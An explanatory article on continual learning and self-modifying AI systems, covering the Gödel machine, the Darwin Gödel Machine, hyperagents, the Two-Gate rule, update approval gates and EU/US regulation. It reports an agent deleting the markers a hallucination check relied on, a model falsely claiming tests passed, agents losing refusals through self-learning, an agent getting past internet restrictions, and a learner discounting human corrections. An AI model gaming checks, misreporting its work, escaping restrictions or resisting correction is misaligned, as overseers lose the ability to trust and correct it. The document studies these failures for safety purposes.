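| η = 1/t | 0.010 | 100 | 10,000 |
| η = 0.1 | 0.053 | 7 | 7 |

The outer loop selects the average because averaging everything scores best when the true number never changes, as in the design tasks. If the number changes later, the selected rule responds more slowly the longer it has been running.

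Automated searches have produced learners suited to learning periods of limited length. AutoML-Zero evolved shrinking step sizes when training periods were short. VeLO needs to be given the number of steps in a run in advance, which is unknown if learning has no planned end. RL² cleared its hidden state before each new task, so keeping that state through months of use would put the network far outside its training conditions.

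Longer runs don't always cause failure. Celo2 worked well on an ImageNet run 25 times longer than any in its outer loop, although that run used the same dataset throughout. The independent tests of DiscoRL's rule used runs much shorter than the 200 million steps some agents reached during the search, so they don't show how the rule behaves beyond that length.

### Losing the ability to learn, and forgetting

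A neural network can become worse at learning even when its step size stays the same. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of image from ImageNet, and the tasks did not get harder. Networks trained by ordinary backpropagation reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they performed about as well as, or worse than, a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

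Dohare and colleagues then trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using PPO, a standard hand-written method. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and its weights kept growing. A penalty on large weights reduced the problem. They got better results by also resetting a tiny share of the least-used units at each step, a method they call continual backpropagation.

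*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) questions how far these results apply. It argues that most earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly, whereas real environments often change gradually. Simulating a gradual transition between tasks largely prevented the loss of plasticity. But abrupt change can't fully explain the loss, because the robot's performance also collapsed in a constant environment.

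*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on its base method in simulated robot tasks. The paper concludes that the main difficulty there was keeping what the agent had already learned. When new learning damages performance on old tasks, the problem is called forgetting. In the earlier example, the rule with η = 0.1 adapts to a new number quickly but also forgets the old one quickly, while averaging everything does both slowly. Shao and colleagues describe a similar loss in their computer-use agent, which after self-training carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused.

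Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. Every model eventually became worse at this, but larger models did so later. The number of language blocks T before the decline began roughly followed

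T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent individual tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the fitted formula predicts a decline after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation from eight much smaller models, and the changes were small compared with those in the ImageNet experiment. Three models that trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined, so the switching between languages wasn't the only cause.

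Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could not identify a single cause of the decline. Inactive units, growing weights and faulty attention patterns all appeared, but none consistently matched it.

### When outputs become training data

A learner can also make its own data worse. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour determines what it experiences, so a robot that has stopped walking collects little data about walking. This makes it hard to tell whether the agent has lost its ability to learn or only its access to useful experience.

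In the shop example, customers' reactions drive the loop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested a similar loop by simulating conversations with users and training models on the ones that users rated highly. The models ended up more dishonest when some of the users were biased than when all of them were normal. The effect was larger when the models imitated the chosen conversations than when they used a method designed to learn from preferences. Because the users were simulated, the size of the effect with real people is unknown.

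A loop of this kind doesn't require an agent that plans to influence its users, as Krueger and colleagues' news recommender showed.

### Which of these failures are peculiar to machine-designed learners?

Most problems with learning in use also affect hand-designed learners. People designed backpropagation, PPO and the memory systems in the misevolution study, and all of these went wrong without any outer loop. A generated learner that changes its weights or stores experiences can fail in the same ways.

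Automated design adds the risk that a search will build in an assumption nobody stated. A statistician who averages all past measurements knows that this assumes a fixed target, but if an evolved program does the same thing in a more obscure way, its users may not notice. For example, some AutoML-Zero programs calculated their step size from the average of the weights. If the weights drifted over a very long run, the step size could drift too. Hand-designed methods can also contain bad assumptions, but people have used Adam for years on runs of many lengths, while a newly generated rule has been tried only on its design tasks and a few tests.

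A fair comparison would run a generated learner and a hand-designed one on the same changing data for much longer than the design tasks lasted. Luo's test of Disco103 against DQN with reversed controls is a small step toward this.

Another remedy, specific to automated design, is to include change in the design tasks. In the example with noisy measurements, suppose the true number shifts by 1 halfway through some of the 100-step tasks. On those tasks, the average ends halfway between the old and new values, which adds 0.25 to its squared error. If more than about 17% of the design tasks include such a shift, the outer loop selects the constant step instead of the average. Testing candidates on much longer runs could also expose slow failures such as the robot's collapse, but scoring each candidate over 10,000 steps instead of 100 takes 100 times as much computation.

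## What happens when a program can rewrite how it improves?

When an agent adds notes to its memory or retrains its weights, a fixed update function f usually determines the change. Self-modification changes f as well, so a mistake in f can affect every later change, including attempts to correct it. Early theorists wanted the program to prove that each change was an improvement, but the systems people have built rely on tests instead.

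### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, a logician who studied formulas that refer to themselves.

The program starts with two parts. One acts in the environment, for instance by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility to be maximised. The utility is typically the expected sum of rewards from the present time t to the end of the machine's life, T:

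u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher tries out pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and a proof, until it finds a valid proof that

u(switch to the replacement now) > u(keep the current program)

The machine then runs the replacement, which may overwrite the proof searcher too.

The right-hand side covers everything the current program might still do, including finding a better replacement later. Suppose a rewrite worth 110 is available now, but the current program would soon find another and end up with 125. Keeping the current program is then worth 125, so the first rewrite fails the test. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources.

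Useful proofs are rarely available, however. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some good rewrites. A real machine, with limited time to search, would miss many more. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. But programmers improve software without proofs all the time, by trying changes and measuring the results. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the language model's training and on the task, and nobody has axioms for either.

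*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the outside world rest on assumed probabilities and are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

A machine that rewrites its proof searcher has to rely on proofs it has not yet seen. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this difficult.

Let T be a proof system and let □φ mean "T proves φ". For T to trust its own proofs about φ, it must prove □φ → φ, which means that φ is true if T proves it. Löb's theorem states:

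if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system cannot prove "if this system proves the statement, then the statement is true" unless it can already prove the statement. For example, a system that could prove this about "0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

Now suppose that a machine acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and that it considers building a successor with the same policy and the same T. It first has to prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It knows that the successor will take action b only if T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b really is safe, it needs

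□(b is safe) → (b is safe)

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that b is safe. The first machine would therefore have to check all the successor's possible actions in advance, which defeats most of the purpose of building a successor that can reason for itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to establish trust the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed it in 2013 for a chain of agents, each of which must prove that building the next one achieves the goal.

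A stronger proof system only partly solves this problem. Let T₁ be T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true. A machine that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁. Each successor must then use a weaker system than its parent, so a machine that starts ten levels above T reaches T after ten successors.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the same difficulty in a machine that considers changing its own source code, and suggests restricting which parts of the code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referring sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this problem.

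The obstacle does not rule out every rewrite. If new code does exactly what the old code would have done, only sooner, the machine may be able to prove the benefit without trusting any future proof. The obstacle also depends on demanding certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

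### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. Zhang and colleagues started with one coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent can change its own code, but the language model's weights stay fixed.

In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests this new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects how often the system picks it as a parent.

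Keeping weaker agents turned out to be useful. The best agent on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

Each candidate here also does part of the outer loop's work, because it writes the next candidate. An agent that gets better at editing code should therefore get better at improving itself. After 80 iterations, the scores had changed as follows (Polyglot is a set of programming tasks in several languages).

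| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The gain on Polyglot shrinks from 24 points to 16.5 on the full benchmark, which is still large. A drop is expected when a search chooses its winner by the score on a small set of tasks. The search was also slow, taking about two weeks for one run on SWE-bench.

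The successful changes let the agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace one piece of text instead of overwriting the file, and use a language model to choose among several attempts. These features also improved results with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%.

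Two control experiments support the design. In one, the first agent wrote all the changes, so improvements in editing ability could not help the search, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change held back the later ones.

The system still chooses parents mainly by their own scores, which may not predict how good their descendants will be. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of a clade (an agent and its descendants).

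### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a result as plain text without running anything. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed although it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to 1 point per task for avoiding imitations, and up to 2 if it also used real tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

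In 150 iterations, one line of agents scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by methods such as removing invented tool calls from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

The search rewarded the change regardless of why the language model made it. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", so the code alone doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the check or just reorganising its records.

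The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they saw more exploits of this kind when the functions were visible. But hiding them was not enough, because they relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit. To protect an evaluator, developers must therefore also protect the signals it uses.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its test and its method of self-improvement both being coding tasks. An agent that gets better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. People also wrote the prompt that tells each agent how to look for its next improvement, and the agents can't edit that prompt.

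*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and several universities, made this part editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent received the locations of the code and past results, the number of iterations left, and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with an earlier system, Gödel Agent, whose procedure for making changes is also editable.

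Some parts stayed fixed. The hyperagents could not change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, they also could not change how the system chose parents. It gave each agent the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − μ))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, μ is the average score of the best three agents, and n is the number of its working children. Suppose μ is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 0.4 and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

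On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 after 80 iterations. The original Darwin Gödel Machine gained about as much, but people had designed it for coding. Zhang and colleagues then ran 100 iterations on two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored robots on walking forward, while the held-out task was to raise the body as high as possible, which jumping does better than standing tall.

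The table gives median held-out scores over five runs, except for the first agent and the hand-designed solutions.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
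| Darwin Gödel Machine with a prompt adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hand-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The agents improved at judging papers by less than the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 suggests. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An agent can get about half the papers right by accepting almost all of them, and one version in the logs accepted 94% and scored 52%. Most of the rise therefore required only valid answers. The interval for the hyperagents' score, 0.590 to 0.750, also includes the hand-designed reviewer's score of 0.630.

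The hyperagents did significantly better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine and both reduced versions, but not significantly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine with an adapted prompt. Even the significant results are based on little data. If the statistical test compared five pairs of runs, it could give a p-value below 0.05 only in its one-sided form, and only if the hyperagents scored higher in every pair. The comparison also fixed the number of iterations rather than the amount of computation. An evolved agent could call the language model more often than the initial agent, so some of the gain may come from heavier use of the same model.

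Some changes altered the improvement procedure itself. Meta agents wrote code to track scores across versions and store their conclusions. According to one stored note, version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, version 64 had a better balance at 61%, and version 66 overcorrected and fell to 52%. On 100 papers, the standard error of such a score is about 5 points, so the drop to 52% is plausibly real, but the difference between 63% and 61% could easily be chance.

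### Does a better improver help with a new task?

The strongest evidence that the hyperagents had become better at making improvements comes from a task they had not seen, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues transferred different parts of hyperagents from the earlier runs to this task and kept the meta agent fixed, so that it could improve only the task agent. They measured the gain in test score after 50 iterations.

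| Part transferred | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the runs had produced a procedure that worked beyond the tasks on which it evolved. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same experiment. However, the starting agents again scored near zero on the new task, the first one because of its output format. Part of the gain therefore again came from learning to give valid answers.

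The early advantage from transfer also shrank with time. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 iterations, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations in all these settings, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

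Another experiment let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Averaged over paper review and robot design, the test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-designed rule, but none of these differences was significant. In every run, the agents replaced random choice with a rule similar to the bandit strategy UCB1, so the search rediscovered a known method, as it did in AutoML-Zero.

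For safety, the researchers ran all generated code in isolated containers with no general access to outside networks and limits on time, memory and computation. They hid the test tasks from the agents, logged every prompt, tool call, code change and result, and had people supervise the experiments. They acknowledge that hiding the test tasks does not stop an agent from gaming the scores used for selection. They expect such safeguards to become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems grow more capable.

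### When a learner can become too flexible

Tests can mislead a self-modifying program even if it never alters the evaluator. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a program that can change which predictors it is able to learn. The more predictors it can choose from, the more likely one is to fit the available data by luck.

The measure of flexibility here is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. A family is distribution-free learnable if, for any error margin ε and failure probability δ, some fixed number of examples, the same for every distribution, is enough to find a predictor whose error is within ε of the family's best with probability at least 1 − δ.

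Let G contain every predictor that the program could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. The theorem states:

G is distribution-free learnable if and only if VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K

The theorem applies a standard result about fixed families to the family of all predictors the program might become. If the family's VC dimension is at most K, a number of examples roughly proportional to (K + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough. If the VC dimension is unlimited, then for any number of examples m there are 2m points that the family can label in every possible way. If the labels of these points are random, some predictor in the family matches all of them, but m examples reveal at most half and the learner can only guess the rest. Its expected error on these points is therefore at least 1/4, however large m is.

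Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial of degree d:

w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d x^d

A one-variable polynomial of degree at most d can change sign at most d times. With d = 1, its sign can label any two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points plus, minus, plus, which becomes possible when d = 2. In general, the VC dimension is d + 1. A learner with m different training points can therefore fit any labels perfectly, including wrong ones, once d reaches m − 1.

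Raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit, because each family contains the one before it. A learner that judges itself by its fit to the data thus has a reason to keep raising d as new examples arrive. Each step looks like an improvement, but the guarantee gets weaker. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the possible gap between training error and true error is about √((d + 1)/10,000):

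| Degree | VC dimension | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 2,499 | 2,500 | 0.50 |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

With a gap of 0.5, a predictor that fits every training example might do no better than guessing. A cap on d would prevent this. Changing the optimiser while keeping d fixed would not cause the problem, because the family of possible predictors would stay the same.

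Limiting each version of the program separately is not enough. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but a program that can move from any such family to any other can reach every predictor.

Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. The theorem concerns the worst possible distribution, and large neural networks often predict well in practice even though they could fit random labels. The theorem also does not show that every unrestricted learner will keep expanding. To reach that conclusion, Wang and colleagues assume a utility that directly rewards greater capacity.

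For actual programs, the size of the bound matters more than whether one exists. A program of at most 100 kilobytes has at most about 800,000 bits, so if each program makes fixed predictions, the VC dimension of the whole set is at most about 800,000. Hyperagents limited to that size would meet the theorem's condition, but the guarantee would be too weak to be useful for a search that uses 100 papers.

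### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that accepts a change only if it passes two gates. Let R be a predictor's true error and R̂ its error on validation examples, which the learner does not use for training. The first gate requires

R̂(new) ≤ R̂(old) − (2ε + τ)

Here τ is the smallest true improvement worth accepting, and ε allows for measurement error. The second gate requires the new family to lie inside a fixed collection of predictors with VC dimension at most K.

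The cap makes it possible to choose an ε such that, with high probability, R and R̂ differ by no more than ε for every predictor in the collection at once. A change that passes both gates then satisfies

R(new) ≤ R̂(new) + ε ≤ R̂(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ

So the true error falls by at least τ. With n validation examples, ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). The table uses K = 10, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.01, and again omits constants.

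| Validation examples | ε | Required fall in measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0036 | 0.017 |

If the current error is 0.30, no change could pass with only 100 validation examples, the number the hyperagents had for paper review. With 10,000 examples, a change would pass only if it lowered the error to 0.218 or less. So the rule rejects many real improvements unless there is a lot of data.

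In return, the learner can reuse the same validation examples for any number of changes, because ε already covers every predictor in the collection. This removes the usual problem of choosing a predictor that scored well by chance, provided that someone fixes the collection, K, ε and τ before looking at the validation data. The rule also limits how many times the program can change. If its error starts at 0.30 and the best predictor in the collection has an error of 0.05, it can accept at most 0.25/0.01 = 25 changes.

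These guarantees hold only while the gates stay in place. A program that can edit its own rule for accepting changes could lower τ or raise K. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the cap. The last option needs another check on the gates, and they do not claim to have solved that regress. The Gödel machine has the same problem, because it has to approve the version of itself that will judge its later changes.

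The rule also assumes that training and validation examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A learner in use can easily violate this. The customer-service agent at shop A, for example, changed its own future data by giving more refunds. A change could pass both gates on last year's conversations and still do badly on the conversations it leads to. New validation examples would bring the test up to date, but the agent's behaviour would have influenced them too.

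## How can further learning be kept within agreed limits?

A self-modifying learner could remove limits written into its own code, so limits on further learning have to be enforced from outside, by software or an organisation that it can't change. Developers also have to decide how much learning to allow, from none to continuous learning under supervision.

### From a frozen learner to a monitored one

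The strictest choice is to freeze the learner at release. It can still go wrong in new situations, but it can't drift through its own learning. The freeze has to cover everything that carries experience from one task to the next. Fixed weights did not protect the coding agent in the misevolution study, because its notes alone weakened its refusals. But a frozen learner can't follow changes in the world. In the earlier example of estimating a number from noisy measurements, suppose the number shifts by 1 after release. A frozen estimate stays wrong by about 1, while the rule with a constant step of 0.1 makes up half the shift in seven steps.

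A developer can instead permit changes only to named parts, for example by letting an agent store notes but not retrain its weights or edit its update function. This prevents bad edits to the update function, which would affect every later change. It can also greatly reduce performance, as it did when the hyperagents' improvement procedure stayed fixed. The permitted parts can still do harm, as the coding agent's notes did.

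Under batch approval, the learner updates a copy of itself, and users keep the last approved version until the copy passes a set of tests. This can keep a sudden collapse from reaching users if the tests detect it, but it also delays improvements. With approval every four weeks and a week of testing, the newest experience that the users' version has learned from is between one and five weeks old.

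The most permissive option lets the learner change while people use it, with software that monitors its actions and can restore an earlier version. This preserves almost all the learning, but monitoring takes computation, and some harm happens before anyone reacts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious problem within another 30. If a shop used the same timetable for an agent that handled 1,000 conversations an hour, and the share ending in refunds jumped from 5% to 50%, the agent could give about 450 extra refunds in the hour before staff paused it. Restoring the earlier version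 would not recover that money.

### One update through a gate

Batch approval has to catch changes like the one at shop A, where the customer-service agent learned to give more refunds because customers rated them highly. The agent gave refunds in 5% of conversations at release and in 15% after three monthly updates, and the fourth update would raise this to 21%.

The operator first saves a complete copy of the approved version, including its stored conversations. The operator then tests the updated version on 400 harmful requests. These are the same every month, so the operator can compare scores and notice if an old fault returns. Next, both versions handle 10,000 new conversations in a trial. The ratings and refunds below follow from the earlier model of the shop, and the other figures are invented.

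| Check | Earlier version | Updated version | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 400 | 396 | 395 | at least 392 | pass |
| High ratings in fresh conversations | 64.5% | 66.3% | no fall | pass |
| Refunds, against the last approved version | 15% | 21% | rise of at most 12 points | pass |
| Refunds, against the version at release | 5% | 21% | rise of at most 12 points | fail |

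The update gets better ratings because ratings caused the drift. Comparing each version only with the last approved one wouldn't stop the drift either. Refunds rise by at most about 10 points in any month, so every update would pass, and refunds would reach 96% after 15 months. The gate needs to compare each update with a fixed version.

Because the update fails, the operator keeps the previous version. If that version keeps learning from the same ratings, it will produce the same update next month, so someone also has to change the feedback or the learning rule. If the update had passed, the operator could have released it to a small share of customers first, with the saved copy ready in case the trial had missed a problem.

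### How a fixed test set wears out

A fixed suite becomes less informative when the learner changes in response to its results. Suppose a suite has 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, and a learner starts by guessing which to refuse. Each update reverses its decision on one request from the suite, picked at random, and the gate accepts the update only if the score rises. Nobody shows the learner the correct answers, but every accepted update gives one away. After k updates, the expected share of correct decisions is

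1 − ½(1 − 1/1,000)ᵏ

This is 55% after 100 updates, 82% after 1,000 and 97.5% after 3,000. On fresh requests, the learner would still score 50%.

Real updates change many decisions at once, so a suite may wear out more slowly. A standard bound covers the worst case. For one version chosen before the test, with n independent test requests, the measured and true pass rates differ by at most √(ln 40 / 2n) with a probability of at least 95%. For k versions chosen in advance, 40 becomes 40k. If each update depends on whether the earlier ones passed, however, there is one possible first version, two possible second versions and four possible third versions. The bound then has to cover 2ᵏ − 1 versions. For 1,000 requests:

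| Updates tested | Margin of error, all chosen in advance | Margin of error, each depends on earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 7 points | 59 points |

A margin of 59 points is useless. Publishing exact scores can make a test suite become unreliable sooner, since a score out of 1,000 reveals more than a pass or a fail. An operator can slow this by reporting only pass or fail, limiting how often each suite is available, and keeping another suite sealed for rare audits. The Two-Gate rule avoids the problem but needs far more data.

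### How much safety can a repair restore?

Rejecting an unsafe update also discards its improvements. Shao and colleagues tried to repair their agents instead. They gave a self-trained model a short round of safety training. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references and to decide independently. In the workflow that chose among three answers, they added a safety instruction to the selection step.

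| What had changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After repair | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory of coding strategies | malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory of past customers and patients | unsafe behaviour | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

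No repair restored the original level. The best result is also uncertain, because it reflects only 13 more safe answers out of 400 requests. The standard error of such a score is about 2.4 points, so chance could explain much of the gain.

An instruction to check outside tools for safety had a larger effect, raising refusals of malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0% with Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents still accepted nearly a third of these projects, and the figures don't show how many harmless ones they would now refuse. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, scanning the code before storing it and having a language model check it again whenever an agent reuses it in a new setting.

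The measurements over time can guide how often to test. During 200 steps of self-training, which changed the model's weights, safety declined gradually, so periodic tests would have revealed the trend. In the single customer-service simulation, which changed the agent's memory, safety collapsed between two checks. Changes to memory may therefore need closer monitoring than changes to weights.

### Can people still correct the next version?

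An update can pass every behavioural test and still make the learner harder to correct. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying agent is safe only if it also remains "teachable", meaning that new human information can still change what it believes and does. They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections but gradually gives the corrections less weight. Nothing looks wrong because its performance on the task keeps improving.

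Suppose each correction closes a fraction w of the remaining gap between the agent's refund rate and the rate its operator wants. Five corrections leave 3% of the original gap if w = 0.5, but 95% if w = 0.01. Agents with these two values could behave identically until someone tried to correct them.

Wang and colleagues propose testing a learner's sensitivity to a batch of corrections. An operator could give the corrections to a copy of the updated version, measure how the copy's behaviour changes on new but related cases, and then discard it. The new cases matter because a learner can memorise each correction as an isolated exception.

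So far the evidence is a small synthetic study, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have validated the idea in deployed systems. A malicious user can also mislead a very teachable agent more easily, so the operator has to control who may issue corrections.

### Rules for medical devices in the United States

Regulators face the same choice, since a one-time approval means less if the product keeps changing. In December 2022, the US Congress gave medical device makers an alternative to freezing their products when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application. Under the guidance for AI-enabled devices that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them,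 and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

For example, a plan for software that detects irregular heartbeats might allow retraining on recordings from new hospitals, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of cases in a specified test. A version that finds only 93% would fail, so the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan.

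Unforeseen changes fall outside the plan and follow the ordinary rules, which generally require a new application if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The statute also allows the FDA to require notification when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the version of the older device authorised before any changes under the plan, which limits drift from one product to the next.

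### Rules for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems, which include those that assess credit or job applicants. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes.

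The exemption does not cover unforeseen changes. According to the recital, if such a change may affect compliance, the result counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, however, the provider carries out that assessment itself. A learner can also change without anyone deciding to change it, so a new assessment may be due without anyone realising. American manufacturers face the same difficulty. The Act addresses it through monitoring after release. The preamble, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, describes monitoring as a way to deal sooner with risks from systems that keep learning, and calls for providers to report serious incidents.

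Another provision concerns learners that influence their own data. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs. This duty covers both foreseen and unforeseen feedback loops, but it sets no numerical limit. Suppose a lender's system learns only from loans it has granted. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one district, it never receives the repayment data that would correct the mistake. The lender could get this data by approving a small random sample of the applicants the system rejects.

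These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act to delay the high-risk rules. For stand-alone systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI in products such as medical devices, National Law Review gives 2 August 2028. The European Commission warns that the regulation also amended Article 43 and that the online text of the Act doesn't yet include the changes, so details of the exemption may differ by the time the duties apply.

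### Safety cases before training continues

Approval can also come before a training run. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

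Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

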